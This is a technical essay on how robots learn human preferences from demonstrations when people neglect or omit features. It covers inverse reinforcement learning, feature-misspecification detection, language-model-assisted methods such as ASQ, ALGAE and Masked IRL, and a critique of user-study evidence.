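Sometimes the person attends carefully to something the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues use their fitted β to detect this. If the robot's features include what the person cares about, some set of weights should explain the behaviour with a fairly high β. If the feature is missing, β is low for every set of weights, because the person seems to be pursuing badly any preference the robot considers. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or refuse to learn from that input.

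In a test of the idea, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's list had three features: efficiency of movement, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations each gave the right weights with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all twelve still gave the right weights, but with a β of about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration.

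Participants then tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not on the list. The robot's belief spread across all the candidate weights at the lowest values of β, and pooling the demonstrations made this clearer.

A single demonstration may not be enough to distinguish a missing feature from noise. When the task was to keep the cup low, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature favoured lowering it to table height at once. One such demonstration was ambiguous, but all twelve together identified the right feature.

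Bobu and colleagues extended the method to physical corrections by comparing the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. A push that is harder than necessary suggests that the person was trying to change something not on the list. In a study with twelve participants, a robot that learned less from such pushes ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the relevant feature was missing from the list. The method made no significant difference when the feature was listed.

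The test can miss a gap when features are correlated. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these paths the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The test can also fail when a person has several aims at once, although the participants prioritised only one feature at a time. If the robot's only feature is uprightness but the teacher is trying both to keep the cup upright and to avoid the laptop, uprightness alone gives a fairly high β of 2, so the test doesn't detect the missing laptop feature.

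Poor fit also doesn't reveal an ignored feature that is on the list, because a weight of zero on clearance explains the inattentive teacher's behaviour very well.

| Problem | Typical symptom | Effect of more of the same data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even noise | All features vary, but good values are more common than bad ones | The ratio of the weights approaches the truth | More demonstrations |
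| Ignored feature | One feature varies as if the person were indifferent to it | The learner grows more certain of a wrong weight | A question about that feature |
| Consistent bias | The same poor choice recurs | The learner grows more certain of a wrong reward | A model of the bias, if the bias leaves a trace of the reward |
| Missing feature | No available weights fit well, unless a listed feature happens to match | The fit usually stays poor | A new feature |

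### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

The symptoms in the table are useful clues, but each depends on assumptions about how people behave. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. They assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

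Any reward at all is compatible with that knowledge, because some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. The coffee teacher might be any of these people:

- someone who wants an upright cup, doesn't care about the laptop and plans well;
- someone who wants both and ignores the laptop;
- someone who wants nothing and makes these movements regardless;
- someone who wants to make exactly these movements for their own sake;
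- someone who wants to spill coffee on the laptop and is as bad as possible at getting what they want.

Moving to another kitchen doesn't help, because all five would behave identically there too. Varied environments reduce the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning only because the observer assumes a particular planner.

A preference for simplicity probably won't eliminate the last three explanations, even though they are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The explanation in which the person wants nothing comes close to this minimum, because it needs only the behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. The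 one in which the person wants every movement for its own sake is nearly as short. A realistic account of human wants and biases is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine.

The hypothesis that the demonstrator wants to spill remains possible for a different reason. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

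Program length depends on the programming language, so the results assume a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. But the sign reversal doesn't rely on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity can't determine whether the person likes or hates spilled coffee.

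### What gets around the result

People often agree when they judge what others want and where they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The per-feature model of the coffee task already makes one such assumption, that no β can be negative. This rules out the would-be spiller and means a feature the person consistently favours must have a positive weight. It doesn't help with the laptop, where the product of β and the weight is zero.

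Shah and colleagues rely on two assumptions. The person must plan the same way across similar tasks, and the observer must either know the reward in some of those tasks or assume the person is close to optimal. When they dropped the second assumption, by giving the network no known rewards and not initializing it as a near-optimal planner, the average score fell from about 86% to roughly zero.

The other solution is to use evidence about how the person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are stronger. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because he is playing confidently. These two rewards are opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning and tell what each step referred to would see whether she estimated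 her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

A robot can change what its teacher is thinking about, even though it can't inspect the teacher's reasoning. This is why Merker and colleagues call their query a "causal intervention". In the earlier example, ten demonstrations left the learner with a probability of about 34% that the person cared about the laptop. Suppose the robot now says it is unsure about the laptop, and the person attends to it with β = 1. Someone who cares about the laptop will keep clear of it 88% of the time, and someone who doesn't will do so half the time. If the next five paths are all clear, the probability that the person cares rises to about 90%.

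Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the robot can ask questions. Their observer already knows how the person would respond to any question, and a planner that ignores the laptop even after the robot mentions it would fit those responses too. To learn from the answer, the robot must assume that people attend to a feature when asked about it. That is still an assumption about the planner, but it is much easier to accept than standard IRL's assumption that people attend equally to everything they care about without prompting.

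## Finding which features the demonstrations failed to teach

A robot that can ask questions has to choose which features to ask about, because few people would answer a question about every one. The coffee task, for example, has four relevant features and a table covered with other objects. Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), first uses a language model to discard features that probably don't matter. It then uses the demonstrations to guess which of the remaining features the person was not attending to.

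The guess relies on variance. Someone who is watching the cup holds it at nearly the same angle in every demonstration. The distance from an ignored laptop depends on whatever else shapes the path, so it tends to vary more. For each feature, ASQ takes the totals from the n demonstrations and computes their sample variance, where φ̄ᵢ is the average total:

σᵢ² = [(φᵢ(τ₁) − φ̄ᵢ)² + … + (φᵢ(τₙ) − φ̄ᵢ)²] / (n − 1)

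Roboticists have used variability across demonstrations before, usually to decide which features matter. *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) estimated task priorities from it, and *Shades of Success* (2026) describes consistency across demonstrations as a sign of which variables are relevant. This implies that a robot can disregard a feature that varies a lot. Merker and colleagues think such a feature may be unimportant, or the demonstrations may have failed to teach it, and their robot asks the person about it.

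Research on human movement gives some reason to expect the signal. According to the minimal intervention principle, people correct a deviation only when it interferes with their goal. If the goal is to touch any point on a line, the endpoints of their movements should vary more along the line than across it. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* showed that a simulated arm can produce this pattern even without sensory feedback, if it stiffens its muscles suitably in advance. But Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, studied a static three-fingered grasp and found that people also control some things that make no difference to the task. The steadiness of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the person cares about it.

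### Comparing each variance with a reference

A variance of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the feature varies when people attend to it. To estimate this, Merker and colleagues simulated one person for every possible subset of the features. Each simulated person optimised the features in their subset (β = 80), ignored the rest (β = 0), and gave 20 demonstrations. With four features, there were 16 simulated people, of whom eight optimised any given feature and eight ignored it. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at random from each person's 20 and computed the variance. They then fitted one chi-squared distribution to the variances from the people who optimised the feature and another to the variances from those who ignored it.

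These two reference distributions show how probable an observed variance is if the person attended to the feature and if they didn't. ASQ uses them to score every hypothesis H about which set of features the person ignored:

P(H | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(H) × P(σ₁² | o₁) × … × P(σₖ² | oₖ)

Here oᵢ is 0 if H includes feature i among the ignored ones and 1 otherwise. ASQ keeps the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

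Suppose the feature is the average distance from the laptop in metres. The reference variance is 0.01 for someone who attends to the laptop, a typical spread of 10 cm, and 0.05 for someone who ignores it, a spread of about 22 cm. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. With ten demonstrations, if the sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, the odds that the person ignored the laptop are:

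odds = (0.01/0.05)^4.5 × exp[4.5σ² × (1/0.01 − 1/0.05)] ≈ exp(360σ²) / 1,398

| Observed variance | Odds after 10 demonstrations | Odds after 3 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38 to 1 for "attended" | 2.2 to 1 for "attended" |
| 0.02 | about even | about even |
| 0.03 | 35 to 1 for "ignored" | 2.2 to 1 for "ignored" |
| 0.05 | 47,000 to 1 for "ignored" | 11 to 1 for "ignored" |

Three demonstrations are often too few here, but ten are usually enough. Even with ten, the test would wrongly flag an attended feature about 3% of the time and miss an ignored one about 7% of the time. If the person attends to three features and ignores the fourth, the test would classify all four correctly about 84% of the time.

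If the laptop's variance is 0.03 and the other three features have the same references and a variance of 0.01 each, the hypothesis that the person ignored only the laptop gets a probability of 90%. None of the other 15 subsets gets more than 3%.

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to over a million for twenty. Merker and colleagues give this as one reason to shorten the list of features first. But their formula multiplies a separate term for each feature, so if the prior also treats features separately, the robot can find the best subset by judging each feature on its own, which takes only twenty comparisons for twenty features. The doubling is a bigger problem for the simulated demonstrators, since there is one for every subset, although a random sample of subsets might be enough.

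### Where the variance misleads

**The feature had little room to vary.** Suppose the laptop is again in a far corner, where the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about it, and its distance from the cup stays between about 75 and 85 cm. The variance might be 0.002, which under the reference distributions above gives odds of 680 to 1 that the person was attending to the laptop. If the simulated demonstrators had worked at the same table, the two distributions would be nearly the same, and the robot's belief would stay close to its prior. That would be the right conclusion, but ASQ would still have to classify the laptop as attended or ignored, because it keeps only the likeliest subset.

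Merker and colleagues didn't test this case, because their simulated demonstrators failed to teach a feature only when they ignored it. Other methods that look for consistency have a related problem. *K-VIL* (2022), which learns geometric constraints from demonstrations, produced superfluous constraints on certain tasks when it had only three demonstrations. An additional demonstration relaxed them. In the coffee task, an extra demonstration would help only if someone moved the laptop first.

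ASQ uses a feature's variance, not its average, so a habit can look like attention to that feature. Someone who always takes the same short route, 10 cm from the laptop, shows almost no variance in that distance. A learner that relies on ASQ's diagnosis may conclude that the person wants the cup near the laptop.

**The right value depends on the scene.** A careful person might keep a full cup 40 cm from the laptop and an empty one 10 cm away. Five perfectly consistent demonstrations of each have a combined variance of 0.025, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 that the person ignored the laptop. Computing the variance separately for full and empty cups would solve the problem, but the robot would first have to identify fullness as relevant. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), the robot learns such dependencies by showing people two situations and asking which one is better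 in terms of a single feature. When the stove is off, a person can answer that any two distances from it are equally good.

**Features are correlated.** The formula assumes that the variances are independent once we know which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. Suppose holding the cup upright restricts the arm enough to remove 64% of the variance in distance from the laptop. The variance for someone who ignores the laptop then falls from 0.05 to 0.018, and the formula gives odds of about 2 to 1 that they were attending to it.

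As a remedy, the robot could compare the whole pattern of variances with each simulated person separately, instead of pooling everyone who ignored the laptop. The pattern for someone who attends only to the cup would then include the cup's effect on the laptop distance. However, the robot would have to score every subset of features, because it could no longer judge each feature on its own.

**The person is less steady than the simulated one.** If an attentive person's true variance is 0.02 instead of 0.01, because they are tired or new to the robot, the test will flag the feature 43% of the time. Tiredness should raise the variance of every feature at once, which might help the robot recognise that the person is tired, but ASQ compares each feature with a fixed reference. ASQ also treats a person as either fully attending to a feature or ignoring it for the whole session, whereas a person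 may well watch the laptop only while the cup is passing it.

How often these problems would arise with real people is unknown. Merker and colleagues tested the detection step on simulated demonstrators who followed the same model as the reference distributions. In their user study, the robot always named the correct feature, regardless of the demonstrations. In the follow-up study, they found that the detector sometimes flagged features that the simulated demonstrator had taught well, which made the questions that relied on its diagnosis less effective.

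The user study also shows that paying attention to a feature doesn't always make people's behaviour more uniform. When the robot asked people to focus on their distance from a person, the standard deviation of that feature across participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 when it gave no guidance. For the laptop it was 0.137, compared with 0.062. Some participants thought they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and others thought they should stay as far away as possible. These figures measure variation between people, whereas ASQ measures variation within one person's demonstrations. However, one person could also try both interpretations.

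### Separating inattention from indifference

No statistic of the demonstrations, including variance, can show whether a person overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. If ASQ used variance alone, it would flag the distance to an apple on the table as readily as the distance to the laptop, even though the apple distance varies only because nobody minds how close the cup gets to an apple. The robot therefore needs some other reason to ask about the laptop and not the apple.

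ASQ uses a language model to judge which features matter before it computes any variances. Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and the full list of features, then asked, for each feature in turn, whether a "typical human" would consider it necessary. They told the model to label a feature relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and irrelevant if in doubt. In a version of the coffee task with four extra objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), this filter let the robot focus its questions on the features that mattered.

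A made-up example shows how much the filter contributes. Suppose 90% of people care about keeping coffee away from a laptop and 5% care about keeping it away from an apple. People who care about an object fail to attend to it 30% of the time, and the variance is high whenever a person doesn't attend. If both distances vary widely, the probability that the person cares is 0.27/0.37, or 73%, for the laptop and 0.015/0.965, or under 2%, for the apple. The variances are equally high, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's prior estimate of how many people care about each object.

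That is a problem for people with unusual preferences. If the bowl on the table is a family heirloom, its owner may want the coffee kept well away from it, but a filter based on what typical people care about is likely to discard that feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations. This would help someone who doesn't mind about the laptop, but not the owner of the bowl, because the filter would already have removed the bowl from the list.

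The demonstrations could sometimes reveal the error. If the owner steers round the bowl every time, the low variance is evidence that the bowl matters, but ASQ doesn't compute variances for features the filter has removed. A robot could compute them for every feature and ask about any that the language model labels irrelevant but the person seems to treat with care.

In the follow-up study, Merker and colleagues made the filter less abrupt. They asked the language model about each feature ten times. If a majority of the answers were "irrelevant", they pulled the feature's weight towards zero with a strength proportional to the size of the majority. This softens the filter only slightly, because six votes out of ten still give 60% of the full strength, and the spread of plausible weights is then only about 29% wider than after a unanimous vote. The ten answers also come from the same model,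 so they measure its consistency and can't show whether this person is typical.

In a study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, twelve people taught a robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. Six had broadly the same preference about the person, and seven had broadly the same preference about the stove. The others had their own variants, so a robot designed for the most common preference would have suited only about half of them. This is only indirect evidence against the filter, because people differed over how the situation should change a feature's importance, not over whether the feature mattered at all.

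### Proposing features that explain the demonstrations

Language models can also add features to the list. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced a method called ALGAE for robots whose feature list is incomplete. The robot starts with a single feature, its distance from the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. It fits weights to its current features by inverse reinforcement learning and finds the trajectory that scores highest.
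2. It gives a language model, GPT-4o, this trajectory and one of the person's demonstrations, and asks for one new feature that explains what the person did better.
3. The language model writes code to compute that feature, and the robot adds the feature to its list.
4. The robot fits the weights again, and stops if its best trajectory is now close enough to the demonstration.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one relevant feature missing at a time. They scored the robot's chosen trajectory from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When the missing feature was distance from the laptop and the laptop then moved, ALGAE scored 0.93. A language model that proposed all the features at once, without seeing any demonstrations, scored 0.54, partly because it tended to include many irrelevant features. ALGAE did less well when the missing feature was distance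 from the person and the person's position changed. It scored 0.53, the same as a language model that chose both the features and the weights by itself.

Deciding when to stop was easier in these experiments than it would be in a kitchen, because Peng and colleagues compared the trajectories using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. They suggest a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

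ALGAE needs the demonstrations to show the preference. If the person consistently keeps away from the laptop and the robot doesn't, the language model can explain the difference. If the person ignored the laptop, a demonstration may pass as close to it as the robot's own trajectory does. The language model might still suggest the laptop, based on general knowledge of what people worry about, but the demonstration wouldn't support the suggestion. Even if the robot added the feature, it would fit the weight to the same uninformative demonstrations and could get zero again.

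### Using instructions to mask irrelevant details

Hwang and colleagues do the opposite and use a language model to identify what the robot should disregard. Their method, Masked IRL, learns one reward model for many preferences, and the person supplies an instruction with each demonstration. From the instruction, GPT-4o produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks each number in the description of the scene as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", it would ideally mark the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant.

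The simplest way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a mistake in the mask then hides something important from the reward model for good. Hwang and colleagues instead add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalise the model if its reward changes:

total loss = L_IRL + λ × (sum over irrelevant numbers j of |r(s with j changed) − r(s)|)

The first term measures how badly the reward fits the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the masks count. If only the laptop should matter but moving the person to a random position changes the reward from 3.0 to 3.4, the penalty is 0.4. The model can still use a number that the mask wrongly excludes if the demonstrations support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

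Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. When the language model supplied the masks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty still worked well. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts covering 50 preferences. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by choosing trajectories with its learned reward. Compared with a reward model that used the instructions without masks, this loss was 44.8% lower with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with perfect masks.

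People often give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. To clarify them, a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a fuller instruction. In simulated tests, its proposals included the right one 76.4% of the time. In the resulting masks, 70.5% of the numbers marked as relevant really were, compared with 53.1% in masks based on the vague instructions. However, the share of relevant numbers that the masks marked fell slightly, from 91.0% to 88.2%.

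For an ignored feature, wrongly masking a relevant number is the more serious error. If the person says "Keep the cup upright" and pays no attention to the laptop, the mask will probably exclude the laptop, and the demonstrations won't provide the evidence needed to overrule it. The learned reward will then be insensitive to the laptop by design. In the tests with vague instructions, by contrast, the simulated demonstrator acted on the preference that the instruction left unclear, so the demonstration could supply the missing information. Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, reports Hwang's view that the method can help with important things a person leaves out of an instruction, such as not bumping into a laptop while fetching a snack. That seems plausible if the person's movements show them avoiding the laptop, or if the language model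 guesses that it matters.

| Method | What the language model does | What happens to a laptop that the person ignored |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ | Removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about | It stays on the list, and its high variance prompts a question |
| ALGAE | Adds a feature that explains how the person's path differs from the robot's | The model may not propose it, and its weight could be zero even if it does |
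| Masked IRL | Marks which details are relevant to the instruction | The reward becomes insensitive to it unless the model marks it as relevant |

A robot may need to both add and remove features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) used small navigation tasks to compare ALGAE, which adds features, with a method that starts from a long list and only removes them. Each method scored 1.00 when the task needed only the kind of change it makes. When the task needed both, ALGAE scored 0.59 and the other method 0.43. A combined method, which could also broaden a feature such as "distance from the laptop" to cover all electronics, scored 1.00 on that task and at least 0.91 on all seven tasks.

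The combined method needs a person to watch the robot and say what is wrong, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then uses common sense to interpret the complaint. According to the paper, this common sense handles widely held preferences easily but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". Peng and colleagues report the same limit for ALGAE, which works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

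## Asking for new demonstrations of the underspecified features

Once ASQ has picked out a feature that the person probably wasn't attending to, the robot tells them with a fixed-template message, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that feature. The person carries the cup across the table again, this time thinking about the laptop, and doesn't have to put a preference into words or numbers.

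In Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, the robot uses the person's words to interpret the demonstrations. With ASQ, the robot supplies the words, which is more useful when the person has forgotten about the laptop and so wouldn't mention it.

### Why naming the feature helps

Asking for more ordinary demonstrations does not change β. If the person is not paying attention to the laptop, about half of the next ten paths will again stay clear of it and half will pass close to it, whether or not the person cares about the distance. Naming the laptop in the request is meant to raise β for clearance, so that people who care about clearance demonstrate different paths from people who don't.

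How much this is worth can be worked out from Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a theoretical study of what people's choices between two options reveal when their attention is limited. In its model, an attention multiplier β scales the difference in reward between the options. The Fisher information in one choice, a measure of how precisely it pins down that difference, is

information = β² × q(1 − q)

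where q is the probability of choosing the first option. In the two-feature example, the choice between a clear path and a close one has the same form. With a true weight of 2, a fully attentive demonstration (β = 1) carries about 0.105 units of information about clearance. At β = 0.1 it carries about 0.0025, so it would take 42 such demonstrations to match one attentive one. At β = 0 no number is enough.

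Xing also proves that choices collected without any intervention can't separate attention from reward, just as demonstrations can't. Naming the feature doesn't fully remove this problem, because the robot can't observe how much attention the message produced. Suppose that after the message the person keeps clear of the laptop nine times in ten. The log odds are 2.2, which could mean a weight of 2.2 with β = 1 or a weight of 1.1 with β = 2. Either way, the person seems to care about the laptop, and the even split in the old demonstrations now looks like inattention. An even split after the message is harder to interpret, because the person may be indifferent or may have been too busy with the cup to act on the message.

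### Combining the new demonstrations with the old

The old demonstrations are still the best evidence about the cup, so the robot keeps them. Merker and colleagues assume that the person's true weights stayed the same throughout and only their attention changed. The learner therefore fits one set of weights to both sets of demonstrations, but gives each set its own list of per-feature rationalities:

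P(old, new | θ) = P(old | θ, β_old) × P(new | θ, β_new)

In β_old, the features that ASQ flagged get a low value and the others get a high one. In β_new, the values are reversed because the robot asked the person to concentrate on the flagged features. Each set also needs its own normalising term Z, since Z depends on β. Merker and colleagues tuned the high and low values on simulated data.

The two-feature example shows what goes wrong without this step. The person's true weight on each feature is 2, and in the ten old demonstrations the cup stayed upright nine times and the path was clear five times. Suppose the person watches only the laptop in the new demonstrations, so the cup stays upright about half the time. The table compares a learner that pools all the demonstrations under β = 1 with one that uses β = 1 where it assumes the person was attending to a feature and β = 0 elsewhere.

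| New demonstrations | Pooled weights (upright, clear) | Separately weighted (upright, clear) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2, 0 | 2.2, unknown |
| 5 (3 upright, 4 clear) | 1.4, 0.4 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| 10 (5 upright, 9 clear) | 0.8, 0.8 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| 50 (25 upright, 44 clear) | 0.3, 1.5 | 2.2, 2.0 |

After five new demonstrations, the pooled learner still gives too little weight to staying clear of the laptop, and its weight on keeping the cup upright has started to fall. After ten, the ratio between the two weights is right, but only because the two sets of demonstrations happen to be the same size. By fifty, clearance has more than five times the weight of an upright cup, so the robot will tip the coffee to stay away from the laptop wherever the arm can't manage both. The pooled learner's balance between the features therefore depends on how many demonstrations of each kind someone happened to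 collect. The separately weighted learner doesn't drift this way, and its estimates differ from 2 only because of sampling error. The exact choice of low value matters less, since using 0.1 instead of 0 lowers the estimate for clearance after five new demonstrations only from 1.39 to about 1.34.

The separate weighting assumes, though, that people attend to the laptop in the new demonstrations as reliably as they attended to the cup in the old ones. Someone with only one thing to watch may be more reliable. If their β for clearance is really 2 in the new demonstrations, the learner will attribute the extra consistency to the weight and estimate the weight as 4 instead of 2. Neither set of demonstrations can correct this, because the person never attends to both features at once. Merker and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their follow-up study, where they asked for comparisons instead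 of demonstrations. Directing people to the underspecified features taught the robot about those features quickly but taught it nothing about how to balance them against the rest.

### Tests with simulated people

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated seven-jointed Jaco arm carrying the coffee. For each of 5,000 pairs of start and goal positions, they bent the shortest path in ten random ways, which gave 50,000 trajectories. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more at the robot's request. When the robot named a feature, the simulated person attended only to that feature.

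The comparisons test different parts of the method. One version of ASQ treated all demonstrations alike. An "oracle" version was given the features the person had ignored, which shows how well the method could do if it always identified those features correctly. Two others asked about randomly chosen features, one with a new choice for each demonstration and the other with the same choice throughout.

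When one feature was ignored, ASQ beat both random methods regardless of which feature it was, and it came close to the oracle. It needed fewer extra demonstrations and ended with a higher normalised reward when the ignored feature was the laptop, the person or the cup's tilt. For height above the table, there was little room for improvement because the reward was already high at the start. ASQ also kept its advantage across all six pairs of ignored features, though the size of the gain varied. On a much simpler task, in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid while avoiding an obstacle, it matched the oracle.

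Merker and colleagues then added the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker, which the simulated people didn't care about. The language model removed these irrelevant objects first, and ASQ again matched or beat the random methods in every case. Random questions are a weak baseline, because with eight features and one of them ignored, five independent random picks have only about a 49% chance of including the right one, compared with 76% with four features. A stronger baseline would have been a robot that asked the person to take more care over everything.

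The simulated people also responded to the message exactly as the learner assumed they would. Merker and colleagues point out that the simulation was pessimistic in one respect, because a real person asked about the laptop would probably still take some care with the cup. But it assumed that naming a feature makes people attend to it and demonstrate it well, which could only be tested with real people.

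### Tests with real people

The user study had twelve participants, who guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Unguided:** the robot simply asked for a demonstration.
- **Rollout:** the robot first carried the mug the way its current reward recommended, and then asked for a demonstration.
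- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration focusing on it.

Participants practised with the mug's tilt as the target feature, then did one task targeting distance from a person and another targeting distance from the laptop. They gave three demonstrations for each, for a total of 216 across the study. They could choose among eight end positions for the mug, so someone teaching the robot about the laptop could pick a route where distance from the laptop mattered.

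For each participant, condition and task, Merker and colleagues combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set, learned a reward, and measured how much the normalised reward had changed. On average, it rose by 0.021 with an explanation, and fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation condition differed significantly from both of the others (p < 0.001), which did not differ from each other. The changes were small, about two hundredths of the range of true rewards in the test set. Even so, three more demonstrations from a person who knew the task slightly lowered the normalised reward on average unless the robot had explained what information it needed.

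However, the conditions also differed in how the robot learned from the demonstrations, because Merker and colleagues used the separate weighting only in the explanation condition. When they removed it, the explanation condition scored −0.017, almost exactly the same as the other two. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the trend still favoured the explanation. So the study gives good evidence that the explanation and the weighting work in combination, but much weaker evidence that the explanation itself produced better demonstrations. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a real but modest benefit.

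Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is only justified after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't know what the person was concentrating on. This is half right, because the weighting discounts the old demonstrations on the laptop feature and the new ones on the other features, and only the second discount needs an explanation. A robot that has already diagnosed the laptop as neglected can discount the old demonstrations on that feature however it words its next request. It could then assume that the person attended equally to all four features in unguided new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues report results with the full weighting and with none, but not with this intermediate version, which would be the fairest comparison.

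It might have done well, judging by what participants said about their own demonstrations. There were 24 reports per condition, one for each participant and task:

| Condition | Emphasised only the target feature | Emphasised it along with others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Explanation | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The explanation made clear to people what the robot was missing, while watching the robot move often left them with the wrong idea. But even without guidance, participants reported attending to the target feature in 20 of 24 cases. This isn't surprising, since the experimenters had told everyone about all four objectives and reminded them before each condition. The robot had to correct for neglect in the fixed initial demonstrations, and the study didn't test whether a participant who had neglected the laptop would start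 attending to it when the robot brought it up.

The movements agree with these reports. On average, naming a feature did little to improve it. Merker and colleagues found that when the laptop was the target, the average distance from it was 0.380 with an explanation and 0.378 without guidance. For the person, the averages were 0.418 and 0.412. But participants differed more from one another, both on the named feature, which they interpreted in different ways, and on all the others. When the robot asked about the person, the spread between participants in their distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition, and the spread in the mug's tilt was 1.9 times as large. Naming a feature seems to have let people relax about the others, as the low values in β_new assume.

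The explanation also always named the correct feature. In practice ASQ will sometimes be wrong, and the weighting makes such errors more harmful. If the robot in the two-feature example asks about the cup by mistake, it discards nine good demonstrations out of ten on uprightness and treats the old paths past the laptop as if the person had chosen them carefully. The person then concentrates on the cup, and the weight on clearance stays at zero.

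Merker and colleagues had expected the explanation to make teaching less demanding, but the difference in workload was not significant. Average scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout. Participants moved the same arm through the same task in every condition. Their preferences were also split, with five choosing the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. Some of those who preferred the rollout found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen than to respond to an explanation. One participant who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction.

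### Inattention or indifference?

Naming the laptop is meant to distinguish a person who overlooked it from one who doesn't care about it. The user study couldn't test this because all participants had been instructed to keep the mug away from electronics and people, so none were indifferent. The simulations included people who were indifferent to the apple and the other extra objects, but the language model's filter was responsible for keeping the robot from asking about those objects.

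An indifferent person might well steer round the laptop once the robot has mentioned it, because that seems to be expected. The earlier calculation assumed that an indifferent person would keep clear only half the time, so five clear paths in a row after the message raised the probability that the person cares from about 34% to about 90%. If an indifferent but obliging person would keep clear 80% of the time, the same five paths raise it only to about 45%. In Xing's model, this obligingness would be a default tendency, meaning a push towards one option that doesn't come from the reward, and choices alone can't distinguish such a tendency from reward.

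Economists have used the same kind of intervention under conditions that allow a firmer conclusion. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested whether American shoppers take account of sales tax, which shops usually add at the till. For three weeks they put tags on about 750 products in one supermarket, showing the price with tax included. Sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to comparable products and stores, nearly as much as if the price had risen by the amount of the tax. Most shoppers had evidently been ignoring the tax, although they cared what they paid. In a separate survey, the median shopper knew whether tax applied for seven products out of eight, so ignorance does not explain the result.

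This inference is stronger than the robot's for two reasons. Nobody had told the shoppers to care about tax, so a change in their behaviour could reveal a preference they already had. Chetty and colleagues also knew how strongly shoppers respond to ordinary prices, which gave them a benchmark for full attention. They still worried that the new tags might have put customers off for some other reason, so they checked the result against three decades of data on beer. Taxes included in the displayed price reduced beer consumption far more than taxes added at the till.

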